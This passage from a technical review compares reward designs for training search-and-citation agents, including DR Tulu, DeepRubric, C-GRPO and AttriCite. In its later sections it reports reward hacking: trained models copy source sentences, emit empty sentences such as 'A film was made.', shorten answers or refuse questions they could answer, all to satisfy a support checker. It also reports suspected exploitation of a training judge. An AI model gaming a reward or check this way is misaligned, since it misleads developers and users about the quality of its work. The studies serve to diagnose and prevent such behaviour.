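| Outcome reward alone | 28.7% |

Without the check for links, the agents learned to earn credit with things that matched isolated statements but were unrelated to the final answer, and the accuracy gain over GRPO shrank by more than half. To produce the full benefit, the agents therefore had to show that the facts supported by sources also formed an argument for the answer.

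The January 2026 version of the paper, including its appendix, has no experiment that removes the citation check and keeps the other two checks. An agent rewarded for naming everything in the question, in a connected chain, might search more thoroughly even if nobody checked its sources. Without that comparison, the accuracy gain can be credited to CaRR as a whole but not to its citation check. Other researchers could run the experiment, because Zhang and colleagues have released the reward program, the trained models, and the training questions with their statements.

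Average accuracy also varied with the weight of the CaRR score, $\alpha$. It was 30.8 percent at 0.1, 36.6 percent at 0.3 and 32.4 percent at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight distracts the model from finding the correct answer. They compared the weights on the same four tests as in the main comparison, so some of the lead at 0.3 may come from reporting the setting that happened to do best on those tests.

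EG-GRPO, a method by Luo and colleagues, offers indirect evidence about the role of citations. The program that generates its training questions also records the facts needed to answer each one. A judge reads what the agent retrieved and identifies the step at which each fact was first supported. The agent earns credit for that step, whether or not its final answer cites the source. In a preliminary test with 320 questions, the median correct rollout found support for 42 percent of the facts, compared with 26 percent for the median wrong one.

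EG-GRPO was more accurate than C-GRPO on all five tests at both model sizes, by an average of 3.7 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. Unlike C-GRPO, it also assigns credit to individual steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citing. But the result shows that rewarding an agent for finding evidence can raise accuracy even when the agent doesn't have to cite that evidence in its answer.

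### Credit for wrong answers

E-GRPO does the opposite of C-GRPO: it keeps the reward for correct rollouts unchanged and gives partial credit to wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a question about who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director has nearly succeeded, yet an outcome reward gives it zero, the same as an agent that found nothing.

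E-GRPO searches the agent's reasoning for the exact names recorded when the question was built. A rollout with a wrong answer earns 0.3 times its share of those names, divided by the highest share in its group. E-GRPO doesn't check sources, so an agent that remembers or guesses a name gets the same credit as one that found it on a page.

In tests on a sample of questions, correct rollouts mentioned more of the right names than incorrect rollouts did in 1,939 cases, and fewer in 487. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model with both GRPO and E-GRPO. E-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.2 and 0.9 points respectively, on the same four kinds of test that Zhang and colleagues later used. E-GRPO's agents also made fewer tool calls than GRPO's, whereas C-GRPO's agents made more. Higher accuracy therefore does not require more searching, and the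 number of tool calls is a poor measure of how well an agent has checked its answer.

The two groups disagree about whether wrong answers should earn anything. Zhao and colleagues say partial credit helps because the model can learn even from groups in which all eight rollouts are wrong. But if one wrong rollout earns 0.3 and the other seven earn 0, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a correct rollout would get if the other seven earned 0. Zhang and colleagues argue that this misleads the model, particularly early in training, when few rollouts are correct. In their rerun, E-GRPO was 2.0 points worse than GRPO for the larger model at 64,000 tokens and slightly better in the other three comparisons. When they extended CaRR credit to wrong answers, accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training.

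The groups used different base models and training questions, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. The failed extension of CaRR is the more worrying result for citation rewards, because the extension gave wrong answers credit for their supported statements. C-GRPO avoids this problem by rewarding support only when the answer is correct. Developers who train agents to write long reports can't use this safeguard, because they have no known answer to check against.

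### Rewarding the source an author chose

Published papers contain a different kind of known answer, the source an author cited for a particular sentence. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recover that source. The researchers hid one citation in a passage and had the model search Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. The model had at most five actions to search, read and select a paper. The reward was 1 if it selected the paper the author had cited, and 0 otherwise.

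This reward doesn't need a judge model, because a program can compare the identifiers of the two papers. The model can't invent a source, since it must select a paper that its searches returned. The task also trains the model to find the right source for a given claim, which DR Tulu's citation reward only encourages indirectly.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 350 passages from computer science papers published in 2024 and tested it on 299 passages from 2025, with no overlap in the papers it had to find. The figures are percentages over three test runs:

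| Model | Search returned the right paper | Selected it when returned | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.6 | 84.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after training (AttriCite) | 68.1 | 87.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9 | 89.8 | 63.7 |

Training raised accuracy by 10.4 points (95 percent interval 6.4 to 14.5), mostly by improving the model's searches. For a passage stating that a "single direction" inside a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests, the untrained model ended up searching for the psychology of decision making. The trained model kept the claim's distinctive words in its searches and found the paper immediately. Training also raised accuracy on 143 passages from biomedical papers, from 42.9 to 54.1 percent. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger open model without this training, scored highest on the computer science passages, at 72.0 percent.

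Choi and colleagues also tried adding a bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the search results. With 350 training passages, the bonus lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 52.0 percent. With 1,000 passages, it made little difference. They did not compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful searches, so a simpler method might have produced the same gain.

Whether this makes citations more reliable depends on how well human authors cite. The researchers examined 100 of the passages and found that the cited paper directly supported the claim in 68, partly supported it in 5, gave background in 20, and was only related in 6. One case was unclear. An agent that cited the same papers as the human authors would get a perfect score on these passages, even though only about two-thirds of its citations would directly support the claim.

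The reward can also penalize the model for choosing a suitable source. For 15 of the 100 passages, the reviewers found another paper that could plausibly have been cited. In one test passage, an author credits the FlashAttention technique with saving memory on graphics processors and cites the second paper on it. The trained model chose the original paper in all three runs and scored 0, although only the original has memory efficiency in its title.

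## Training experiments on long reports

Long reports have no known answer to check against, so an agent trained to write them learns whatever its developers' criteria reward. In DR Tulu, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Shao and colleagues revise the criteria throughout training. Zhu and colleagues set theirs in advance and derive each question and its criteria from the same evidence. Both groups also reward citations. In one DR Tulu comparison, a copy of the agent trained without this reward for a while.

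### Criteria that change during training

Before DR Tulu's training begins, a program runs a search on each question, and a language model reads the results and writes a set of criteria that are used throughout training. If the search on Marrowby returned the monitoring report, one criterion might be that the answer gives the 30 percent fall in nitrogen dioxide. A model without the search results would probably write a vaguer one, such as "discusses air quality".

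At each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at a question. GPT-4.1 compares the attempts and the text each one retrieved, then proposes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths that the existing list misses. If two of the eight reports compared Marrowby with a nearby town that had no zone, GPT-4.1 might add a criterion for such a comparison. Negative criteria describe faults and subtract from the score. An answer that meets three positive criteria of weight 1 scores 1.00, but only 0.67 if it also has a fault with a weight of −1.

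A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores all eight reports on each criterion. The program deletes any new criterion on which all the reports get the same score, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. The program then ranks the remaining new criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps at most five for each question.

This ranking favours criteria against common faults. A criterion that four of the eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that all but one report meets has 0.33. If only one of the eight reports invented a statistic, the criterion against doing so could rank below five others that divide the group more evenly, and be dropped.

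Shao and colleagues tested negative criteria in a small experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, the model underlying DR Tulu, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of giving a language model retrieved text. The model had no search tools, and the only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the paper that first proposed the technique. Some answers contained Python code, including a program that loaded an imaginary file of survey responses and ranked them by similarity, as if the request had been about a questionnaire.

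The initial criterion did not penalize irrelevant code in answers. In a second run with evolving criteria, new negative criteria penalized it, and fewer answers contained code than in the run with the initial criterion alone.

DR Tulu's rubric judge receives only the question, the answer and one criterion, without the cited passages. It can therefore detect code in a survey paper, but often can't detect an unsupported claim. The model that writes the criteria is given what the agent retrieved, so it could write a criterion against a particular false figure. But only the citation reward tests whether each citation supports its claim.

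### Searching before writing the criteria

Criteria based on search results are more specific than those a model writes from memory. Shao and colleagues found that 22 percent of closed-book criteria, which a model writes without searching, stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 56 percent of the initial search-based criteria and 52 percent of evolving ones. These facts need to be accurate because a false criterion trains the agent to repeat a falsehood. A GPT-4o model with web search checked them and gave average accuracy scores of 94, 97 and 100 percent respectively. It was instructed not to lower the score for facts it couldn't verify, so the perfect score means that it found no errors, though it may not have confirmed every fact.

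To find out whether better criteria produce better agents, the researchers trained three copies of a fine-tuned model for 500 steps each. For one copy, they used the same general criteria on every question: comprehensiveness, thoroughness, few factual errors and coherence. They tested the models on ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench, HealthBench (medical conversations) and ResearchQA (academic questions from many fields).

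| Criteria used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General list | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The copy trained on search-based criteria did best on average, mainly because it avoided losses. All three copies improved substantially only on ScholarQA-CS2, the one test whose score here includes citations. The copy trained on the general list gained 7.2 points on that test but scored lower than before on the other three.

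The citation reward may explain this pattern. In their ablations, the researchers switched it off only after step 650, so it was probably active throughout these shorter runs. The copy trained on the general list, which doesn't mention citations, still improved on the test that scores them. Another possible explanation is that these runs used only scientific questions, which resemble those in ScholarQA-CS2, but this fits less well with the drop in scores on ResearchQA, another academic test. Separate citation scores for the three copies would help to decide between the two explanations.

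Adding evolving criteria to the search-based ones raised the average score on three of the tests by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over 2,500 training steps. Both versions did better than a run with random rewards. This control was important because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the reward is meaningless.

### What the finished agent gained

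For the final agent, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example rollouts, most of them from GPT-5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps on about 9,000 questions, which took 70 days. These are its scores on ScholarQA-CS2:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B with search tools | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (rubric score) | 42.8 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
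| Answer precision (relevance of the text) | 92.1 | 91.0 | 98.8 |
| Citation precision | 53.7 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Citation recall | 40.3 | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| Overall | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |

The overall score is the average of the four measures above it. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's overall score by 16.0 points, and most of that gain, 11.3 points, came from the two citation measures. The content of its answers also improved on other benchmarks, with scores rising from 38.1 to 52.8 on HealthBench, from 68.5 to 75.7 on ResearchQA, and from 39.0 to 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench.

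Zhang and colleagues found that training on short answers improved long reports. DR Tulu shows some transfer in the other direction. Its reinforcement learning included only long-form questions, but average accuracy on three sets of short questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent.

The benchmark's judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the citation gains can't come entirely from learning the preferences of GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training. However, the benchmark measures much the same things as the citation reward, so an agent trained with that reward should do well on the benchmark. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed sequence of search and writing steps built on Claude Sonnet, scored higher than DR Tulu on both citation measures, with 92.4 for precision and 81.2 for recall. A system can therefore score well on citations without this kind of training, although DR Tulu used a much smaller model.

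Higher training rewards did not always mean higher benchmark scores. A version without fine-tuning received more reward during training than the fine-tuned version but scored much lower on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that their training criteria differ from those in the benchmarks, and that the agent may also have exploited the training judge's preferences.

### Switching the citation reward off

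The agent trained on several rewards at once, so its results alone can't show which one improved the citations. To test the citation reward, Shao and colleagues made two copies of the agent at step 650, when its benchmark scores had begun to rise clearly. They trained both to step 1,300 with the same settings, except that only one kept receiving the citation reward.

| Steps 650 to 1,300 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
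|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The copy without the reward did slightly better on average, but a difference this small could be noise. Two evaluations of the finished DR Tulu with the same browsing tool gave scores of 88.3 and 87.2 on ScholarQA-CS2, and 52.8 and 54.0 on HealthBench.

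Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric reward, rather than the citation reward, produced most of the improvement. This is convincing for the content of the answers, but it is less clear whether the rubric can also keep citations accurate, because its judge never sees the cited passages. The rubric might help indirectly, since an agent that has to state specific facts needs to find good sources for them.

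The agent may instead have already learned to cite well by the time the two copies separated. Fine-tuning alone can't explain this, because it left citation precision at 65.3 and recall at 51.6. But both copies had also received the citation reward for 650 steps. The experiment therefore tests whether continuing the reward helps, and can't show how an agent would cite if it had never received the reward.

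It's also possible that citations got worse and the published scores concealed it. HealthBench, ResearchQA and the quality score from DeepResearch Bench don't measure citation accuracy. ScholarQA-CS2 does, but the comparison gives only its overall score, in which better content can offset worse citations. This appears to have happened later in DR Tulu's main training run, as shown by combining the published scores with those that Zhu and colleagues list for two earlier versions of the agent:

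| Point in the main run | Citation reward | Content | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Not yet used | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Step 1,900 | Off since step 650 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Step 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, citation precision fell by 2.0 points and citation recall by 2.4, but the overall score rose by 0.1 because content improved. These changes are not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. The researchers ran out of search credits after step 1,000, so the search tool returned errors for part of this period. This may have affected how the agent cited.

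The main run provides more direct evidence that the agent's citations declined without the reward. Shao and colleagues had switched the reward off because it had stopped improving performance and the calls to the judge slowed training greatly. At step 3,350 they switched it back on because citation performance had dropped, and they kept it on until step 4,000.

Switching the reward off may have made little immediate difference because the agent's eight attempts at a question already had similar citation scores. But if some attempts later start to cite badly, training no longer penalizes them. The rubric still rewards fuller reports, and each added claim needs a source. Recall ended at 71.6, below its level at step 1,000, even though the reward was active for the last 650 steps.

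On this evidence, the citation reward probably helped early in training, and the agent needed it again later. The comparison at step 650 is good evidence that developers can suspend the reward for several hundred steps without lowering overall quality, but weak evidence that they can omit it altogether. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the fine-tuned model, one with the citation reward from the first step and one without it, and comparing their citation precision and recall separately.

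### Starting from the evidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that even a model with search results has to guess what a good report should contain. Their method, DeepRubric, starts by finding evidence. A program takes a topic from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia or from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 divides it into narrower questions. For example, it might divide low-emission zones into air quality, health and cost, and then health into asthma and heart disease. The program retrieves documents for each question and keeps only the questions that the documents can help answer. The questions form a tree with at most three levels of division and an average of about 39 endpoints.

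DeepSeek-V3.2 then selects about five of the tree's endpoints and works back up, merging them step by step into one research question. It also writes about seven criteria from the endpoints' evidence. About 58 percent of the criteria are factual and come with supporting documents for the judge. The others concern reasoning, such as whether the report compares two policies. GPT-5.1 checks each question against its criteria and evidence. It revised 91.5 percent of the examples, most often because the question and the criteria didn't match, and dropped 7.9 percent, leaving 9,064 examples.

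During reinforcement learning, the agent searches the same two collections that the program used to build the questions, so it can usually find evidence for what the criteria require. Real questions often lack good evidence, and an agent trained this way may get little practice in reporting that it found none.

The agent started from the same Qwen3-8B model as DR Tulu. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200 example reports by GPT-5.1, then trained it for 140 steps with the combined reward described earlier. Its scores on ScholarQA-CS2 were:

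| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.9 | 61.4 | 79.5 |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| After 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.0 |

Here fine-tuning accounted for about 80 percent of the total gain in precision and two-thirds of the gain in recall. In DR Tulu, reinforcement learning accounted for most of both gains. This is surprising because DR Tulu's fine-tuning used about 80 times as many examples. However, many of those examples were short answers, and Shao and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on the full set slightly reduced citation scores. How much a citation reward can improve an agent therefore depends heavily on the examples used to fine-tune it beforehand.

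DeepRubric and the finished DR Tulu had very similar citation scores. DeepRubric's precision was 1.0 point higher, and its recall was 0.6 points higher. This suggests that neither way of writing criteria has a clear advantage for citations. The comparison doesn't show whether the citation reward was necessary, because both agents received one.

### Comparing the criteria

DeepRubric's main advantage is that it takes less compute to train. Its reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues compare their agent with DR Tulu at step 1,900, which had taken about 9,700 GPU-hours and averaged nearly the same on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench (68.2 against 68.3). The finished DR Tulu averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks, by its own published scores. Zhu and colleagues later doubled their training set and reached 69.4.

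Part of DeepRubric's saving over DR Tulu came from searching local collections instead of the live web, and the two groups also used different processors. But DeepRubric also needed fewer rollouts, 71,680 against DR Tulu's 486,400 at step 1,900, and neither local search nor faster hardware explains that difference.

To test the criteria themselves, Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions and the reward weights fixed and changed only how a model wrote or revised the criteria. Each version trained for 75 steps:

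| Source of the criteria | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 85.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, without revision | 83.8 | 65.6 |
| Question alone (closed-book) | 83.2 | 64.8 |
| Question and search results | 80.6 | 63.3 |

The evidence tree produced the best agents even without the revision step, although the unrevised version led the closed-book one by only 0.8 points. Criteria written after searching did 1.5 points worse than criteria written from memory, whereas in the DR Tulu experiment they did 1.1 points better. Both gaps could be partly noise. The questions also differed, because DeepRubric's combine several narrower ones, and a single search for the whole question may return passages about only some of them.

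All five versions kept the citation reward, so the comparison doesn't show its effect. It also gives no separate citation scores, so the 4.5-point spread on ScholarQA-CS2 could reflect better content, better citations or both.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their criteria can be used to detect false statements. They took 750 reports by their own agent and made a second version of each with three to five facts changed, for example by altering a date or turning "was not replicated" into "was replicated". A judge scored both versions. The original scored higher in 93.9 percent of pairs with criteria from the evidence tree and in 86.8 percent with search-based criteria, counting each tie as half.

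This is useful evidence that a rubric can penalize factual errors, which a citation score misses if the source contains the same error. But the test compares versions that differ only in the planted errors. In training, a report with an error may be better organized or more complete than the others in its group and still get the highest score. The criteria also cover only a few facts per report, so a false detail outside them would probably not lower the score.

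### Human readers and quality scores

All these benchmark results depend on judge models, so Zhu and colleagues also asked people with research experience to compare reports from DeepRubric and DR Tulu without knowing which agent had written them. Three people rated each of 30 pairs, and the majority decided the result.

| Question | DeepRubric better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and support | 15 | 8 | 7 |
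| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Overall preference | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Even if readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13 percent of the time. The researchers treat the result as a check on the direction of their findings. On citation quality, readers most often judged the agents tied, which matches the agents' similar citation scores.

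One example from DeepResearch Bench shows why quality scores can't replace such checks. The task was to summarize what large consulting firms had done in AI. DR Tulu wrote that several important items "were not retrievable in this session" and declined to make claims about them. Its answer scored 24.7 for comprehensiveness, against 47.1 for DeepRubric's. Zhu and colleagues chose the example to show that their agent organizes material better, and the lower score may be fair. But none of the benchmark's four quality measures is designed to credit an agent for leaving out what it couldn't support.

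### Other rewards for long reports

*O-Researcher* (2026) describes an agent whose reward is weighted 0.6 for report quality, 0.2 for tool use and 0.2 for correct format. A judge model rates quality by comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, the same four measures that DeepResearch Bench uses. An agent could raise this reward, and its benchmark score, without citing more accurately.

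Other experiments include citation support among several rewards. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) uses one reward that compares the agent's citations with a reference set and falls to 0 if any citation is invented. This is much stricter than DR Tulu's citation reward, which deducts 0.04 points when one source in ten is invented.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a reward that would close some of the loopholes in DR Tulu's formula. A judge extracts claims from whole paragraphs and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. In "They fell by 12 percent," for example, it would replace "they" with "asthma admissions in Marrowby." The judge checks each claim only against the citations in its own paragraph, so a good source elsewhere in the report doesn't help. It also cross-checks the claims against one another. It could then check a summary such as "the zone has made Marrowby's children healthier" against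 the findings it summarizes, whereas DR Tulu's judge may exempt it. But the final score is still an average over claims, so the agent can raise it by leaving out doubtful ones.

The benchmark scores of agents trained on such mixtures can't show what the support reward contributed. That requires comparing versions with different rewards. Two papers from August 2026 do this in settings somewhat different from deep research. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trains models to write long answers without unsupported statements. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from images of documents and to locate the evidence in them. The table compares them with the two experiments on deep research agents:

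| Experiment | What differed between versions | Main result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Citation reward on or off, steps 650 to 1,300 | Averages of 60.6 and 61.2 | The effect of continuing the reward on overall quality |
| Zhu and colleagues | Source of the criteria, with the citation reward always on | Averages from 63.3 to 67.1 | The effect of the criteria on overall quality |
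| *MCite-RL* | With or without all citation rewards | Citation precision of 36.1 and 20.6 percent, answer accuracy of 60.0 and 54.2 percent | The effect of the citation rewards on citations and answers |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | Support reward combined with proxies or with a rubric | Support scores of 0.308 and 0.273 for the Qwen model | The trade-off between support and coverage |

*MCite-RL* gives the clearest evidence that a citation reward improves citations, because it tests training without the reward and measures citation precision separately. Its results are consistent with those for CaRR, where rewarding support made short answers more accurate. But even with the rewards, barely a third of the model's citations counted as correct. DR Tulu's fine-tuned model already had a citation precision of 65.3 on a different test, so a similar reward would have less room to improve it. Finding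 a passage in a document image is also a different task from supporting dozens of claims in a report.

The versions in *From Refuse to Richness* differ in how they encourage the model to write enough. One version adds $\log(1+F)$ to the support reward, where $F$ is the number of supported sentences. Going from 5 supported sentences to 10 adds about 0.6 before any weighting, and so does going from 10 to 20, so each additional sentence adds less. This version also rewards the model when a judge prefers its answer to one from the base model. It had the higher support score, but the logarithmic term rewards any supported sentence, whether or not it was needed to answer the question.

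The rubric version instead rewards answers for covering what the question asked for, and one unsupported sentence doesn't cancel that credit, but its answers were somewhat less well supported. A rubric without any support reward did well on checklist tasks and open-ended writing, but the paper argues that it gave the model no incentive to support every factual sentence. DR Tulu's rubric would have the same weakness without its citation reward.

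Rewarding support without also encouraging coverage made answers much shorter within a few training steps in one of the two models tested, because a shorter answer is less likely to contain an unsupported sentence.

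## Experiments on how models exploit rewards for support

A model can raise a reward for support without finding better evidence by leaving out doubtful claims or by copying sentences from its sources, since a passage always supports its own words. Both are forms of reward hacking, or raising a score without the improvement it was meant to measure. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models with support as the only reward to see which shortcuts they would take, then designed a reward that gives no credit for copied sentences.

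### Why copying raises the reward

In these experiments, each prompt contained a question, a few passages, and instructions to write a complete answer in the model's own words without citation markers. The models did not search. A small checker model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence of the answer. A sentence counted as supported if this probability was at least 0.5, and the reward was the share of supported sentences.

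Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fell in runs of five or more consecutive words that also appear in the passages. They called all other sentences authored. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored, and the passages support a share $s_c$ of the copied ones and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones. The number of supported sentences is then $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho$ for the copied share $n_c/n$, gives the reward:

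$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If copied sentences are supported more often than those the model writes itself, the model can raise its reward by copying more. Before training, the passages supported 95.8 percent of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 84.7 percent of those it wrote itself. At these rates, answers that copy a fifth of their sentences would get an average reward of 0.869, and answers that copy four-fifths would get 0.936. The reward would rise only because the model wrote fewer sentences itself, since the ones it did write would be no more reliable.

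The gap was wider on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for plain explanations. The same model's support rates there were 97.0 percent for copied sentences and 76.1 percent for authored ones, so the same increase in copying would add 0.125 to the reward instead of 0.067. The model therefore had a stronger incentive to copy on questions whose answers it had to compose itself.

A more accurate checker would not remove this incentive. Pham and colleagues also examined RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the errors, and found errors in 1.9 percent of copied sentences and 12.2 percent of authored ones. Some of this difference may arise because authored sentences are harder to get right, for example when they combine two passages, but the checker is correct to treat copied sentences as usually supported. It also accepted authored sentences more often when they resembled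 the passages, passing 74.8 percent of the least similar third and 91.4 percent of the most similar third.

### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. These are the results on ASQA:

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
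| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Exact match is the percentage of the known short answers that appear in the text. An empty sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

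Plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward while making the answers much worse. By the end, 81 percent of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. The final reward of 98.9 is also higher than the 95.8 that copying alone would give at the original support rates, so the model must also have raised it in some other way, possibly by cutting answers to the single sentence most likely to be supported.

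Llama-3.1-8B learned a different way to exploit the reward. After plain GRPO, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match was only 0.5. It copied very little, so a reward for support does not always lead to copying. It may lead to any kind of sentence that the checker accepts.

A KL penalty lowers the score as the model's word probabilities move away from their starting values. Here, the penalty kept the amount of copying close to its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would only reduce both the use of the shortcut and the gain in reward, because training would still favour whatever raises the reward.

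The copy penalty was just large enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. The model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. Its reward stayed at 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. In response to an ELI5 question about what Linux is and why it is popular, the model said that the passages did not contain the answer, although they described Linux as an operating system and gave reasons for its popularity in web hosting.

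Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. When the better-supported answer was marked as better, copying rose to 53.4 percent. Keeping only pairs in which both answers copied about equally did not stop the model from learning to copy, and copying still rose, to 44.9 percent.

None of these runs rewarded the model for answering the question. Deep research agents are usually also trained with a rubric, so they would lose most of their reward if they refused or answered in one sentence. A rubric does much less to prevent copying, because a copied sentence can supply a required fact as well as one the model writes itself. The copying is therefore more likely than the collapse in length to appear in deep research agents.

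### Crediting only what the model writes

GRPO adds to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated its effect on sentences in answers sampled before training. Among the sentences whose probability would change, 75.5 percent of those that were authored, supported and not empty would become more likely, as would 72.0 percent of the copied ones and 58.8 percent of the empty ones.

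Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives each sentence its own credit and its own advantage. A sentence has to pass three tests to earn credit:

- The copy test gives zero to a sentence if at least half of it is copied.
- The vacuity test gives zero if the checker accepts the sentence from the question alone.
- The support test gives zero if the passages do not support the sentence, and otherwise gives more credit the surer the checker is.

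For a sentence that passes the copy and vacuity tests, the credit depends on the checker's probability of support, $p$:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

A sentence gets no credit at a probability of 0.5, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at certainty. ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but compares each sentence's credit with that of every sentence in all the answers to the same question.

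Suppose a model writes two three-sentence answers to the question "How did air quality change after Marrowby opened its low-emission zone in 2019?" The passages support all three sentences in answer 1 and two of the three in answer 2.

| Answer | Sentence | Credit | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copied from the monitoring report | 0 | +1.00 | −0.84 |
| 1 | "Marrowby opened a low-emission zone in 2019." | 0 | +1.00 | −0.84 |
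| 1 | Authored, $p$ = 0.9 | 0.85 | +1.00 | +1.19 |
| 2 | Authored, $p$ = 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +1.55 |
| 2 | Authored, $p$ = 0.6 | 0.26 | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| 2 | Authored, unsupported | 0 | −1.00 | −0.84 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and the empty one, but discourages the best of the six sentences because it shares an answer with an unsupported claim. ASC reinforces only the two sentences with strong support. It slightly discourages the sentence whose probability is 0.6, even though that sentence passes every test, because its reward is below average.

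Copied, empty and unsupported sentences always have the lowest credit in their group, so ASC never reinforces them. ASC also rewards the model less for deleting doubtful sentences. Removing the unsupported sentence from answer 2 would raise the answer's reward to 1 under GRPO, which would increase the credit for every remaining sentence, but under ASC their credit would not increase.

The same tests could cause problems in a research report. An exact quotation earns no credit, even if the wording matters, and a sentence that only introduces the next topic earns none either. If other sentences in the group earn credit, training makes the model less likely to write either kind.

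### What the new reward achieved

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested each on five sets of questions, three of which they had not used in training. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38 percent and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46 percent. Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, judged the errors, and a second checker counted the supported sentences.

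These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five sets. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does but gives each one full credit for support, without applying the copy and vacuity tests.

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
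| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

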